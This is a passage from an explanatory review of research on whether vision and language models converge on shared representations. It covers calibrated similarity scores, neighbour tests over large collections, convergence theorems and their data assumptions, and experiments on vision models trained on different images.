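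They also acknowledge that researchers may have caused some of the convergence. Many researchers try to build systems that reason and perform as people do, which could lead to human-like representations even if other kinds of intelligence are possible. Designs that suit the available computer chips also have an advantage. The vision and language models in the Wikipedia comparison were all transformers, the type of network behind most current language models, so they shared a basic design despite their different training data.

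### Correcting for the size of the models

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, identified two ways that large models can get higher agreement scores simply because they are large.

One involves a model's width, the number of values it uses to represent each item. If two unrelated models use thousands of values for each of 1,024 items, some of those values will vary together by chance, and CKA adds up these chance correlations. The CKA score for unrelated models therefore grows roughly in proportion to d/n, where d is the width and n the number of items. In the Wikipedia comparison, d/n was as high as 8. The neighbour score is much less vulnerable because its chance level, k/(n − 1), does not depend on width.

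The other involves depth, the number of layers. Two models with 12 layers each have 144 pairs of layers to compare, and two with 48 layers have 2,304. A researcher who reports only the best pair gives the deeper models more chances to score high by luck.

Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by measuring how high the score would be if the images and captions were unrelated:

1. Calculate the score s for the real pairs.
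2. Shuffle the captions so that they no longer match the photographs, and calculate the score again. Repeat this many times.
3. Find the threshold t that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceed.
4. Report (s − t)/(1 − t), or zero if s is below t.

If s is the highest score across all pairs of layers, the researcher searches all the pairs again after each shuffle, so that the threshold accounts for how much searching many pairs raises the highest score by chance.

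For example, suppose a small model has a score of 0.40 and a threshold of 0.30, while a large one has a score of 0.50 and a threshold of 0.42. The large model has the higher raw score, but the calibrated scores are 0.10/0.70 and 0.08/0.58, which both round to 0.14, so the apparent improvement comes from size.

Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models on the same Wikipedia data. They then measured the linear correlation between each score and the language model's capability.

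| Measure | Correlation before calibration | Correlation after calibration |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance, another global measure | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Mutual nearest-neighbour score | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

The trend in global similarity mostly disappeared, but the trend in shared neighbours remained. Comparisons between video models and language models gave similar results. The models' representations matched in which items are close together but not in how close they are. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that models converge on local neighbourhoods. They regard this as a refinement of the original hypothesis, whose main evidence was the neighbour score.

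Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, offer a partial reply about width: real representations are far from random, so results about random numbers may not explain why wider models agree more. In their account, a model represents an object as a combination of a few attributes, each with its own direction in the space of representations. A wider model can keep these directions further apart, so the attributes interfere less and the similarities between objects become more accurate. When they extracted attributes from existing models, the directions overlapped less in wider models. Some of the agreement attributed to size in calibration may therefore come from better representation.

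The same account could explain why the models agree only on neighbourhoods. Objects that share many attributes, such as a sparrow and a robin, will be close together in any good model. But models can weight flight, size or colour differently, which changes the distances between less similar things.

Calibration cannot distinguish the world-driven explanation from the provenance-driven one, because shuffling the captions breaks every connection between them and the photographs, whatever its cause. A calibrated score above zero is good evidence that the agreement is not luck, but the agreement could still come from the way people take and describe photographs.

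### From a thousand items to fifteen million

A collection of 1,024 items is a very sparse sample of the world. In the example with five items, the trout counted as close to the sparrow because there were too few other birds. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, suspected that much of the agreement in the Wikipedia test had a similar cause. They kept the same 1,024 photographs and captions as starting points but searched for their neighbours in collections of up to 15 million items.

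| Items to choose from | Score with ten neighbours | Score with one neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 0.135 | 0.058 |
| 15 million | 0.008 | 0.001 |

With more items available, each model finds better neighbours, but the two models find different ones. For a photograph of a car, the vision model's nearest neighbour might be a car at the same angle, while the language model's might be a caption about the same make of car.

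The score is low in the large collection partly because the test is harder there. Ten neighbours are about 1% of 1,024 items but less than a millionth of 15 million. Two models' lists of ten would almost never overlap by chance among so many items, so even 0.008 is thousands of times the chance level. When Koepke and colleagues counted the nearest 1% of items at every collection size, the agreement stayed about the same. The models therefore agree about which broad group an item belongs to, but rarely about which members of the group are most like it. Koepke and colleagues argue that this is too little to count as convergence on one representation, because identical representations would agree at every level of detail.

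They also use this to reinterpret the calibration results. The ten nearest neighbours among 1,024 items are still a fairly broad group, so the "local" agreement that Gröger and colleagues found may be agreement about general categories.

In an earlier version of the paper, Koepke and colleagues checked whether the neighbour score always collapses in large collections. They compared two language models with each other and two vision models with each other, using a single nearest neighbour. The language models scored between 0.59 and 0.62 at every collection size up to a million, and the vision models between 0.35 and 0.45, so the score can evidently stay high. But each pair came from one model family, so its members shared much more than a type of input. Two language models with unrelated training data would have made a better comparison.

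Another test paired photographs from ImageNet, a collection sorted into 1,000 categories, with captions averaging almost 1,000 words. When each category had 49 photographs to choose from, the vision model's nearest neighbour was in the right category 46% of the time and the language model's 58% of the time. The two models chose the same nearest neighbour only about 11% of the time.

When each category had only one photograph to choose from, the models agreed 23% of the time, although both were right only 12% of the time. They often made the same mistake, such as matching a bookshop with a library. Bookshops and libraries look alike and have similar descriptions, so shared mistakes like this don't show that the models had a common source.

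Poor captions might have caused the low agreement, since a short caption leaves out most of what a photograph shows. Huh and colleagues had anticipated this and found that more detailed captions increased agreement. But when Koepke and colleagues replaced the captions of a million Wikipedia images with detailed descriptions of about 500 words, the scores were higher overall but still fell as the collection grew. One caption can also fit many photographs, and one photograph can have many good captions. Adding such alternatives lowered the scores, though Koepke and colleagues accept that this may be a weakness of the measure.

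### Newer language models

Koepke and colleagues also tested whether the trend with capability held for newer models. They fitted a line to the results for 19 language models that Huh and colleagues had used, relating each model's score on a standard test to its agreement with DINOv2. They then used the line to predict the agreement of 36 newer models. The R² values below measure how accurate the predictions were, where 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than guessing the average, and a negative value is worse than guessing the average.

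| Test of the language model | R² for the original models | R² for newer models |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting text (Wikitext) | 0.73 | 0.49 |
| Common sense (HellaSwag) | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| Science questions (ARC) | 0.70 | −0.58 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 0.43 | −0.66 |
| Logic (LogiQA2) | 0.43 | −1.41 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 0.34 | −1.75 |

The trend partly continued for the two tests closest to predicting text, the task language models first train on, but not for the four tests of reasoning and knowledge. Developers had given some of the newer models extra training in following instructions or in reasoning. Such training may improve answers to mathematics questions without changing how a model represents an image caption. If so, agreement with vision models depends on how well a language model has learned the patterns in text, and the claim that more capable models converge would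 need to be narrowed. The comparison also required access to each model's internal states, so the results may not apply to the strongest commercial models.

Bangachev and colleagues compared language models with models designed to represent the meaning of text, and found that they agreed more on common English words than on rare ones. The disagreement was roughly proportional to one over the square root of a word's frequency, which is also how statistical error shrinks as a sample grows. This fits the idea that more data brings models closer to a shared target, but that target could be either the structure of the world or the way people use words.

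### What people photograph and write about

The provenance-driven explanation is that vision models and language models agree because people made the training data for both. People photograph things they find useful, beautiful or unusual, and they write about much the same things. Cars, for example, are common in both photographs and text because people drive them. Both kinds of model can therefore learn similar things about cars even if neither has access to the world independent of human interests.

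According to this objection, the agreement is real, but Wikipedia, web pages and collections of photographs are not separate views of reality, since all of them record life at a human scale. Adding satellite images and medical scans would broaden the record, but people also designed the instruments that produce them and decided where to point those instruments. In the Wikipedia test, the images and text are linked even more directly, because someone chose each caption to go with its photograph.

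Ramidi and Scharp develop a philosophical version of the objection that distinguishes three claims. They accept that models share a structure, take no position on whether that structure is accurate, and reject the claim that it represents reality at its most fundamental level.

They argue that models can agree about things that don't exist. In models of English and Portuguese, the words for "dragon" are close to the words for "serpent" and "monster", and pictures of dragons are likewise similar to pictures of serpents and monsters. This agreement comes from stories and pictures that people share, not from real dragons.

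Another argument uses an experiment described by John Locke. If you warm one hand and cool the other, then put both in the same water, the water feels cold to the warmed hand and hot to the cooled one. Words such as "hot" may therefore describe people's experience of things rather than a basic property of them. Two models could agree perfectly about such words without revealing anything fundamental about the things themselves.

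These arguments work best against the claim about fundamental reality, but a world-driven explanation doesn't need a claim that strong. Dogs and cars are not fundamental in physics, but the differences between them could still explain why models separate them. Huh and colleagues describe their target as the statistical structure of the events behind the data, which need not be fundamental either.

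Ramidi and Scharp's own explanation is that models learn which words, or which parts of an image, tend to occur together, and that these patterns reflect what occurs together in human experience. People who go hiking see mountains and trails on the same day, so they photograph them together and use both words in the same story. A vision model and a language model can develop similar structures because both learned from records of similar experiences.

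### How far the world's influence on experience answers the objection

The obvious reply is that the world causes human experience. People see mountains and trails together because trails run through mountains. Ramidi and Scharp accept this causal connection and even use it to explain how a language model's words could have meaning. Human experience then links the world to the models, much as natural selection linked poisonous berries to a bird's sense of which colours are alike.

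This reply restores the claim that the models' shared structure carries information about the world. Our photographs and sentences separate dogs from cars so consistently because the two differ in ways that affect people. A model trained on those records can therefore learn real differences between dogs and cars, even though it has never encountered either. Tracing the models' agreement to the provenance of their training data does not show that the agreement reflects only human culture.

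But the reply does not make the models independent witnesses. Suppose, with the same invented figures as before, that people have a 0.9 probability of forming some category if the structure of the world favours it and 0.3 if it doesn't. Suppose also that any model trained on human records has a 0.95 probability of learning a category that people have, whatever the reason people have it. If people and two such models all have the category, the likelihood ratio is

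(0.9 × 0.95 × 0.95) / (0.3 × 0.95 × 0.95) = 3

The models' probabilities cancel, leaving the ratio we would get from people alone. Adding a hundred more models would not change that ratio, just as more newspapers copying one agency report would add nothing to the report.

The reply also cannot show which parts of the shared structure come from the world and which come from people. People record far more about faces, food and vehicles than about most soil bacteria. A model can learn real facts from those records and still pick up human judgments about which differences matter. Agreement between two such models therefore does not show that an observer with other senses and needs would classify things the same way.

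The calculation assumes that models learn about the world only through what people notice, which is not quite true of photographs. A photographer chooses where to point the camera, but the camera also records shadows, textures and background objects that the photographer ignored. A vision model can learn from these details directly, but a language model usually can't, because someone would first have to describe them.

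Agreement between vision and language is therefore mostly limited to what people describe. This may be why Koepke and colleagues found agreement about broad categories but little about individual items, since caption writers are more likely to mention a car than the camera angle. The world-driven explanation also predicts agreement about broad categories, because cars differ more from lighthouses than from other cars. Agreement between separately trained vision models about details that people rarely describe would be better evidence for that explanation, since human language could not easily be the source.

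## What the convergence theorems assume about the data

Several researchers have tried to prove that separately trained models will reach matching representations, instead of only measuring how closely existing models agree. Three of their arguments use different mathematics, but each assumes that the systems have common observations, and shared data enters the argument through that assumption.

### From co-occurrence to similarity

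Huh and colleagues base their derivation on contrastive learning, in which a model learns to tell real pairs of observations from random ones. It runs as follows:

1. The world is a sequence of separate events. Each modality, such as photographs or captions, records every event by a one-to-one rule, so different events always produce different recordings.
2. The learner sees pairs of recordings. Half are real pairs, which come from events close together in time, and half combine two recordings drawn at random. For recordings a and b, the odds that the pair is real are p(a, b) / [p(a) p(b)]. The logarithm of these odds is the PMI.
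3. The learner represents each recording as a list of numbers, f(a). It measures the similarity of two recordings by multiplying the corresponding numbers and adding the results, which is written f(a)·f(b). Training pushes this similarity towards the log odds, so the best learner reaches f(a)·f(b) = PMI(a, b) + c. The constant c allows, for example, for unequal numbers of real and random pairs.
4. A one-to-one recording only renames events, and renaming does not change how often they occur together. Two photographs therefore have the same PMI as the two events they record, and so do the two matching captions.

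A vision model and a language model that both reach the best solution will therefore have the same similarities, apart from the constant. Their designs can differ, as long as each model is flexible enough to reach that solution and the world is smooth enough for that solution to exist.

The probabilities in steps 2 and 3 are frequencies in the training data. Step 4 turns them into frequencies in the world by assuming that each modality records every event. People don't record every event, and what they choose to record can change the PMI.

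### An association that exists only in the record

Suppose that in 1,000 moments, a dog and a sofa are both present in 20, only a dog in 180, only a sofa in 80, and neither in 720. Dogs are present 20% of the time and sofas 10%, so if the two were independent, they would appear together 2% of the time. They do appear together 2% of the time, so their PMI is 0.

Suppose people find dogs on sofas charming and record scenes with both five times as often. The record then has 1,080 entries, 100 of which show both. The ratio inside the logarithm is (100 × 1,080) / (280 × 180), or about 2.14, and the PMI is about 0.76. If people choose photographs and captions in this way, a vision model and a language model will both learn the same association, even though it doesn't exist in the world.

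Not every preference has this effect.

| What people record | Both | Dog alone | Sofa alone | Neither | PMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every moment once | 20 | 180 | 80 | 720 | 0 |
| Joint scenes five times as often | 100 | 180 | 80 | 720 | 0.76 |
| All scenes with a dog five times as often | 100 | 900 | 80 | 720 | 0 |
| Only scenes with a dog or a sofa | 20 | 180 | 80 | 0 | −1.27 |

A general fondness for dogs creates no association between dogs and sofas here, because it increases the number of dog scenes with and without a sofa by the same factor. Leaving out dull moments creates a negative association, as if dogs avoided sofas. Selection therefore distorts the PMI when it depends on the combination of things in a scene, and people often choose scenes for that combination.

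The two models agree on 0.76 only because the same preference shaped both records. If photographers favoured the joint scenes and caption writers did not, the vision model would reach 0.76 and the language model would reach 0. But in the Wikipedia test, each caption belongs to a photograph that someone had already chosen, so the same selection affects both the photographs and the captions.

Huh and colleagues allow a looser reading, in which an "event" is a label that links matching observations and need not be a physical state of the world. On this reading the derivation still holds despite selection, because the events are the 1,080 recorded entries, but the models have then converged on a description of the record rather than of the world.

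Captions also break the one-to-one assumption. Someone who writes "a pet on a sofa" gives dogs and cats the same caption, so the PMI is computed over a category that the writer chose. Huh and colleagues accept that the proof strictly holds only for one-to-one recordings. They suggest that otherwise two models may align only up to a limit set by the information their inputs share.

### Natural latents

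Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, instead consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who each build a probabilistic model of the same environment. Each model contains latents, variables that the agent does not observe directly but uses to explain what it does observe. Wentworth and Lorell ask when Alice can be sure that her latent can be worked out from Bob's, whatever latent he uses.

Suppose the agents observe two things, X₁ and X₂. A latent Λ can have two relevant properties:

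- **Mediation:** once Λ is known, X₁ gives no further information about X₂. In symbols, P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) P(X₂ | Λ).
- **Redundancy:** Λ can be worked out from either observation alone, so Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂.

A natural latent satisfies both mediation and redundancy. For example, if X₁ and X₂ are the detailed states of two well-separated chunks of gas in a sealed container at equilibrium, temperature is approximately a natural latent. You can estimate the temperature from either chunk, and once you know it, learning the state of one chunk tells you almost nothing more about the other. The colour of a bicycle is redundant across small patches of a photograph of it, but it probably doesn't satisfy mediation, because the patches also share the same lighting.

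The translation theorem assumes that Alice and Bob assign the same probabilities to X₁ and X₂, and that each agent's latent satisfies mediation. Under these assumptions, Alice can guarantee that her latent is a function of Bob's if and only if hers is natural.

The "if" part holds because a latent that mediates between X₁ and X₂ must contain any information that both reveal. Alice's latent can be worked out from either observation, so Bob's mediating latent must determine it. For the "only if" part, Wentworth and Lorell point out that Bob could use X₁ as his latent, since X₁ trivially mediates between X₁ and X₂. He could equally use X₂. Alice's latent must therefore be recoverable from each observation alone, which is the redundancy condition.

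The result also holds approximately. In the worked example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, and does the same with another 1,000 flips. Given the second batch, the average uncertainty about the majority in the first is only 0.058 bits, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin toss. The theorem then guarantees that knowing the coin's bias would leave at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about that majority.

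Alice and Bob may satisfy the premise that they make the same predictions because each has studied the world thoroughly, or because both learned from the same unrepresentative archive. Suppose that someone flips two unrelated coins many times and archives only the pairs that match. In the archive, either coin reveals the pair's shared result, and once that result is known, the other coin adds no information. The result is therefore a perfect natural latent. If Alice and Bob both learned from the archive, they are guaranteed to have a variable for it that can be translated from Bob's model into Alice's, even though the coins have no connection in the world. In the full set of flips, the only natural latent would be a constant, which carries no information.

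The agents must also agree on how to divide what they observe into X₁ and X₂. A single molecule does not reveal a gas's temperature, so an agent that divided the gas into molecules would not find temperature redundant. A person and a bee looking at petals do not even make the same observations, because their receptors differ, so the theorem does not apply to them unless they have other observations in common.

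Even when the theorem applies, it does not guarantee representational convergence. Alice might store temperatures in order while Bob gives each one an arbitrary code number. Each could translate the other's variable perfectly, but only Alice would represent 20 degrees as close to 21. Wentworth and Lorell expect many kinds of mind to use natural latents where they exist, partly because these latents are the most compact way to carry information from one observation to another, but they present this as an intuition, without proof.

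Real systems rarely make identical predictions, so it matters whether this premise can be relaxed. *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers* (Cifuentes, 2026) studies this question for transducers, models with hidden states that give the probability of each output after any sequence of actions. For example, a transducer that uses four hidden states to produce alternating 0s and 1s can be reduced to one with two by merging the states in pairs. If the hidden states are vectors that change by linear rules, the smallest transducers with nearly the same predictions can all be mapped onto a common one with a small error. The result also holds, under some further conditions, if the last state, action and output determine the next state. Without such restrictions, it can fail even for simple behaviour. Nearly equal predictions may therefore lead to shared structure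 only in systems that also share a suitable inductive bias.

### Pairs that show the same scene

The most recent of the three arguments is the closest to current practice. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2026) proves a theorem about joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs), which learn to give similar representations to the two members of each training pair. A second part of the training objective prevents the useless solution of representing everything identically.

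The theorem assumes that there are finitely many world states and that each modality records them one-to-one. It also assumes that all modalities draw their training pairs from the same distribution over those states. If the best solution is also unique up to rotation, models trained separately on images and text learn the same representation, except that one may be rotated or reflected relative to the other. Rotation and reflection leave every distance unchanged, so any two things are exactly as similar in one model as in the other.

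The proof relies on each recording being one-to-one, which means that a model of photographs or captions can be rewritten as a function of world states without changing how well it meets the objective. Since both models use the same distribution of pairs, they are solving the same problem. If that problem has only one solution up to rotation, the two models' solutions can differ only by a rotation.

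The model learns which states are similar only from the training pairs. If training often pairs a running dog with a jumping one, the model places those states close together. *Same-State Pairs Make One JEPA Proof of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis Vacuous* (Li, 2026) examines the case in which both members of every pair come from exactly the same state. The objective then requires two recordings of the running dog to match, but does not determine whether the running dog should be closer to the jumping dog than to a bus. With 60 states and 8 numbers to represent each, the best solutions form a set of 436 dimensions, of which rotations account for only 28. The theorem assumes that the best solution is unique up to rotation, so it guarantees nothing in this case.

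Balestriero and LeCun state the theorem for a more general case in which pairs can link different states. But the experiments in their main text pair captions of the same image, and captions are not one-to-one recordings either. They acknowledge that no experiment meets the theorem's conditions exactly and that training on limited data relies on the network's inductive bias. For example, two images of dogs may end up close together because their captions share words, an effect the one-to-one model leaves out.

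The experiments also use an objective that pushes the representations towards a bell-shaped distribution, and the paper assumes that the best solution under this objective is unique up to rotation. Xu (2026), in *Good Views Are Not Enough*, found cases where the assumption fails. In one, two scenes have two possible recordings each, and the model gives each recording a single number. A model that ignored the differences between recordings would produce only two values, which fit a bell curve badly. The values −1.3, −0.1, 0.1 and 1.3 fit better, and the improvement outweighs the penalty for separating recordings of the same scene. Every best solution separates at least one such pair, and swapping its two values gives an equally good solution that is not a rotation of the first. Xu proved this for particular small worlds and settings, so it need not happen in ordinary training.

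### What the captions owe to CLIP

The choice of training pairs matters in practice, whatever the theorem's limits. Balestriero and LeCun trained text models of the same design on the same texts in three ways, then used the mutual nearest-neighbour score to compare each with the vision model DINOv2.

| How the text model learned | Flickr captions, tested on Flickr | Web texts, tested on Wikipedia |
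|---|---|---|
| Pairs of texts about one image | 0.232 | 0.184 |
| Pairs of altered copies of one text | 0.132 | 0.088 |
| Predicting the next piece of text | 0.122 | 0.111 |

The score of 0.184 is higher than that of any language model tested, including Qwen2.5-72B, which scored 0.154 and has more than 600 times as many parameters. The text model had never processed an image.

Its training texts nevertheless contained a good deal of information from vision models. Each image in the web collection came with three texts. One was the alt-text from the web page, and LLaVA, a captioning model, wrote the other two. LLaVA takes in images through CLIP, which was already trained on images paired with text, so two-thirds of these texts describe what CLIP could detect. People wrote the Flickr captions.

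In a smaller experiment, Balestriero and LeCun replaced LLaVA's captions with paraphrases of the alt-text, written without access to the image. The score on the Wikipedia test fell from 0.107 to 0.060. They accept that the comparison with large language models relies on the captioner's texts. But CLIP may not explain the whole drop, because the replacement also removed the second observation of the scene. A paraphrase only repeats what is in the alt-text, so it can't help the model separate the scene from one writer's choice of details. Captions by several people who each looked at the image would distinguish the effect of CLIP from the effect of a second observation.

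The differences within each column of the table cannot come from CLIP alone, since all three models learned from the same texts. But the most successful model was also given information about which texts belonged to the same image. A person or a program had to supply this grouping, and it carries information about images into a model that processes only text.

A video experiment gives more direct evidence that shared pairing produces agreement. Balestriero and LeCun trained one image model on pairs of frames from the same clip and another on pairs of crops from a single frame. The frame pairs fit the theorem better because they are separate observations of one scene, and the model trained on them agreed more with text models. But DINOv2, which had also learned from crops, agreed more with the model trained on crops (0.144 versus 0.132). Two vision models can therefore agree more because their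 training methods match, even when a different method would bring them closer to text.

### What the models converge on

In all three arguments, the systems agree about the distribution that produced their observations. *Reality and Practice*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, bases its alternative to the Platonic reading on this point. The contrastive derivation ends in a statistic of how often things occur together in the data-generating distribution. The mathematics compares only relations between representations, so the proof does not need to assume an ideal reality behind them.

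The alternative draws on the later work of Ludwig Wittgenstein, who argued that the members of a category such as "games" may have overlapping similarities without any one feature common to all. On this relational reading, categories are useful ways of compressing experience, and vision and language are connected through what people do. The shared structure reflects human practice at a particular time, and that practice changes. If people stopped photographing dogs on sofas, the PMI in the example would fall even if dogs sat on sofas as often as before.

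The world still plays a role under this reading, because physical constraints limit human practice. But the derivation does not separate the events' contribution from that of the people who recorded them.

Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, reach a similar conclusion from a problem raised by the philosopher Jerry Fodor. An internal state that becomes active when a dog is present also correlates with the light the dog reflects, and sometimes with a horse in poor light. Correlation alone doesn't settle which of these the state represents. In a model trained on people's photographs, the state would also correlate with the kinds of dog scene that people like to record. Finding a matching state in a second model would not settle the question either if that model learned from similar data. Landau and Keren suggest studying what a model uses the state for, and think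 the evidence from alignment shows only that models develop similar useful structures.

The theorems therefore prove that the systems will agree or be able to translate if they have common observations and the other premises hold. This is still informative because the models in the contrastive and JEPA proofs can have different designs, so agreement does not have to come from a shared architecture. But a conclusion about the world also needs the premise that the common observations represent it fairly, and none of the theorems supplies that premise. If two models agree that dogs and sofas have a PMI of 0.76 when the true value is 0, the error can be found only by counting dogs and sofas in moments that nobody had chosen to record, not by comparing the models.

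## Vision models trained on different images

If vision models agree because they learned from the same data, training them on different data should make them agree less. Researchers have tested this by removing the images that two models share, changing the kind of image, and comparing many existing models. The more agreement remains, the harder it is to attribute it to particular training images. But models with no images in common can still have the same design, use the same labels, or draw their images from the same collection.

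### Classifiers with no images in common

Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, trained pairs of image classifiers. Both models in a pair used ResNet-18, a modest convolutional network, and had training sets of equal size. Within each image category, the researchers raised the proportion of images shared by the two sets from 0 to 1 and measured CKA on test images. They ran a similar experiment with small language models trained on Shakespeare. The values below come from straight lines they fitted to the results.

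| Training data | CKA with no shared examples | CKA with all examples shared |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (small photographs, 100 categories) | 0.45 | 0.57 |
| TinyImageNet (photographs, 200 categories) | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| Shakespeare | 0.80 | 0.87 |

Two CIFAR-100 classifiers trained on identical images reached a CKA of only 0.57, because random choices during training make each network turn out slightly different. Pairs with no training images in common scored about four-fifths as high. Model size can inflate CKA, but it does not explain the rise in similarity with overlap, because all the classifiers were the same size. Li and colleagues also tested variational autoencoders, which learn to compress and reconstruct images. These scored close to 0.99 at every level of overlap, perhaps because they were too small to learn much that could differ.

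Shared examples therefore account for only a small part of the agreement between these classifiers. But both halves of CIFAR-100 still came from the same collection, whose creators gathered the pictures in the same way and sorted them into the same 100 categories.

Two models could learn the same false association from training data with no entries in common. Suppose someone randomly splits the 1,080 entries of the record in which dogs and sofas had a false PMI of 0.76 into two halves, and trains one model on each. Each half will have about 50 entries with both, 90 with only a dog, 40 with only a sofa and 360 with neither. The ratio inside the logarithm is (50 × 540) / (140 × 90), or about 2.14, so the PMI in each half is still about 0.76.

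Another of Li and colleagues' experiments comes closer to changing the source. They trained small language models on combinations of separate bodies of text, such as Shakespeare, simple stories, computer code and textbooks, and varied how many sources a pair of models shared. On text from sources new to both models, the fitted CKA was 0.58 for models with no sources in common and about 1.00 for models with the same sources. The difference was 0.42, compared with 0.07 when the researchers divided up Shakespeare. The results were scattered and the two experiments differed in other ways, but they suggest that a shared source matters much more than shared examples.

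The equivalent experiment with images gave mixed results. When two CIFAR-100 classifiers had more categories in common, their CKA rose from 0.41 to 0.70 on images of handwritten digits, which neither had trained on, but fell from 0.76 to 0.65 on images from the shared categories. Li and colleagues suggest that networks trained on a wider variety of categories spread their representations out more, which allows the representations to differ more.

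### The same images with different labels

The classifiers also shared a task, since both learned to sort pictures into the same categories. To measure the effect of the task alone, Li and colleagues made 800,000 simple images that vary in shape, digit and colour. They trained two networks on the same images, but with labels that described different features.

| Labels for the two networks | Fitted CKA |
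|---|---|
| One learns shapes, the other learns digits | 0.01 |
| Each learns two features, one of which they share | 0.33 |
| Both learn shape, digit and colour | 0.65 |

Networks trained on identical images but for different tasks showed very little agreement about which things were similar. Such agreement evidently depends on which differences training rewards the networks for detecting, as well as on the images themselves.

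This collection is an extreme case because the shape in an image gives no information about the digit, so a network that names shapes can ignore digits completely. In ordinary photographs, features occur together, so a network that learns to recognise birds will probably also learn something about feathers, branches and sky. The number of possible labels also rose from 8 or 10 in the first row to 800 in the last, which may have contributed to the increase in agreement.

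The result still affects the interpretation of the CIFAR-100 experiment. People chose the 100 categories, so the models shared a human source of labels even when their training images did not overlap. Models that learn without labels avoid this particular confound.

### Everyday photographs, satellite images and cells

DINOv3, a vision transformer from Meta, learns without labels, so researchers can train it on pictures that nobody has sorted into categories. Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models*, trained three copies of one version from scratch. Each copy had 300 million parameters and learned from 10 million images, and only the kind of image differed:

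- everyday pictures from public Instagram posts, street views and ImageNet;
- satellite images of the ground, at a resolution of 0.6 metres;
- microscope images of cells, in which fluorescent dyes mark structures such as the nucleus.

The researchers compared each network with human brain activity, using functional MRI scans of eight people who had each looked at thousands of everyday scenes and magnetoencephalography (MEG) recordings of four people as they looked at pictures of objects. MEG tracks the brain's magnetic fields from moment to moment.

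They calculated three scores. For the encoding score, they fitted a linear formula that predicts brain activity from the network's internal state, then measured the correlation between its predictions and the real activity for images they had left out of the fitting. The spatial score measures whether early layers of the network best predict activity in areas near the primary visual cortex, where visual signals first reach the cortex, while later layers best predict activity in areas further away. The temporal score measures whether early layers best predict the brain's early responses and later layers its later ones.

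Training raised all three scores for every kind of image. The network trained on everyday pictures scored highest on all three, with p-values below 0.001, and its advantage extended from the primary visual cortex to parts of the prefrontal cortex. These differences are unlikely to be due to chance, but they may still be small. For scale, the largest DINOv3 model, which learned from 1.7 billion everyday pictures, had an average encoding score of 0.03 before training and 0.09 afterwards. Its score was 0.45 in the part of the brain it predicted best.

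Raugel and colleagues infer that different environments share simple visual statistics, which are enough to give a network representations like those in early visual areas. A coastline, a cell membrane and the edge of a table are all boundaries between regions that look different, so a network can learn about boundaries from any of them. Their result is better evidence for the world-driven explanation than the CIFAR-100 result, because people's choices about which everyday scenes to photograph could not have shaped the satellite or cell images. People still affected those images in other ways, such as when biologists chose which parts of the cell to dye.

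However, the comparison favoured the network trained on everyday pictures, because the people in the scanner were also looking at everyday pictures. The other two networks may have scored lower only because they handled unfamiliar images badly. Recording people's brain activity while they look at satellite and cell images would help test this. Raugel and colleagues also compared the networks with brains, not with one another. The satellite and cell networks might have used different features to predict some brain activity, in which case they would not have converged.

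### What recurs across 162 vision models

Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, took a broader approach. They compared 162 existing models to find out which parts of their representations recur, and whether differences in training data explain why. Their method works as follows:

1. Give each model the same 22,248 photographs, 12 for each of 1,854 kinds of object, and calculate how similar it represents every pair as being.
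2. Summarise those similarities with 50 dimensions. Each dimension gives every photograph a score of zero or more, and photographs that score highly on the same dimensions count as similar.
3. Pair each dimension with one from another model, choosing the pairs that match best overall. Measure each match by the squared cosine, which is 1 if the two lists of scores are proportional and 0 if no photograph has a positive score on both.
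4. Correct for matches that would occur by chance, then average over the other 161 models. The result is the dimension's universality.

For example, suppose a dimension in one model scores bread, cake, a hammer and a wrench at 0.9, 0.8, 0.1 and 0, and a dimension in another scores them at 0.8, 0.9, 0 and 0.1. Both dimensions pick out food, and their squared cosine is about 0.97. A dimension that picks out tools, with scores of 0.1, 0, 0.9 and 0.8, has a squared cosine of only about 0.02 with the first.

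The 8,100 dimensions had universality scores from almost 0 to 0.54. Repeated analyses of a single model typically matched at only 0.84, so the highest score was about 64% of the practical maximum. Mahner and colleagues then showed people the photographs that scored highest on a sample of the dimensions. People found no clear theme in 78% of the least universal dimensions, but in only 4% of the most universal. Of the most universal dimensions, 80% grouped photographs at least partly by a concept, such as food or animals.

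These models therefore agree most about broad kinds of object. Dimensions that separate photographs of the same kind of object, for example by texture or viewpoint, tend to differ between models. Agreement about such rarely described details would have been better evidence for the world-driven explanation.

The researchers repeated the analysis on earlier layers, where agreement was higher. Average universality was 0.38 near the input and 0.20 in the layer just before the output. People judged only 3% of the early dimensions to be purely conceptual, so labels probably did not create most of this agreement. But a network's design also has the most direct influence on early layers, because the image has passed through little learned processing.

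### How varied the training data were

Mahner and colleagues conclude that no single factor, including training data, explains which dimensions recur. For training data, they rely mainly on two comparisons. Six models trained on ImageNet-1K were about as universal as six similar models trained on the much larger ImageNet-21K. Seven CLIP models of the same design, each trained on a different collection of web images and captions, had universality scores that varied less than those of seven models picked at random.

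Neither comparison changed the source of the data much. ImageNet-1K is essentially a subset of ImageNet-21K, and most of the seven web collections draw on Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. More than half of the 162 models were trained on some version of ImageNet, and nearly all the others were also trained on photographs taken by people. None were trained on satellite or microscope images.

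The results differed more when the training images differed more. Mahner and colleagues examined four additional models that had the same design and learned without labels.

| Training images | Average universality |
|---|---|
| Varied objects (ImageNet-1K) | 0.106 |
| Varied everyday pictures (OpenImages) | 0.102 |
| Places | 0.086 |
| Faces only | 0.056 |

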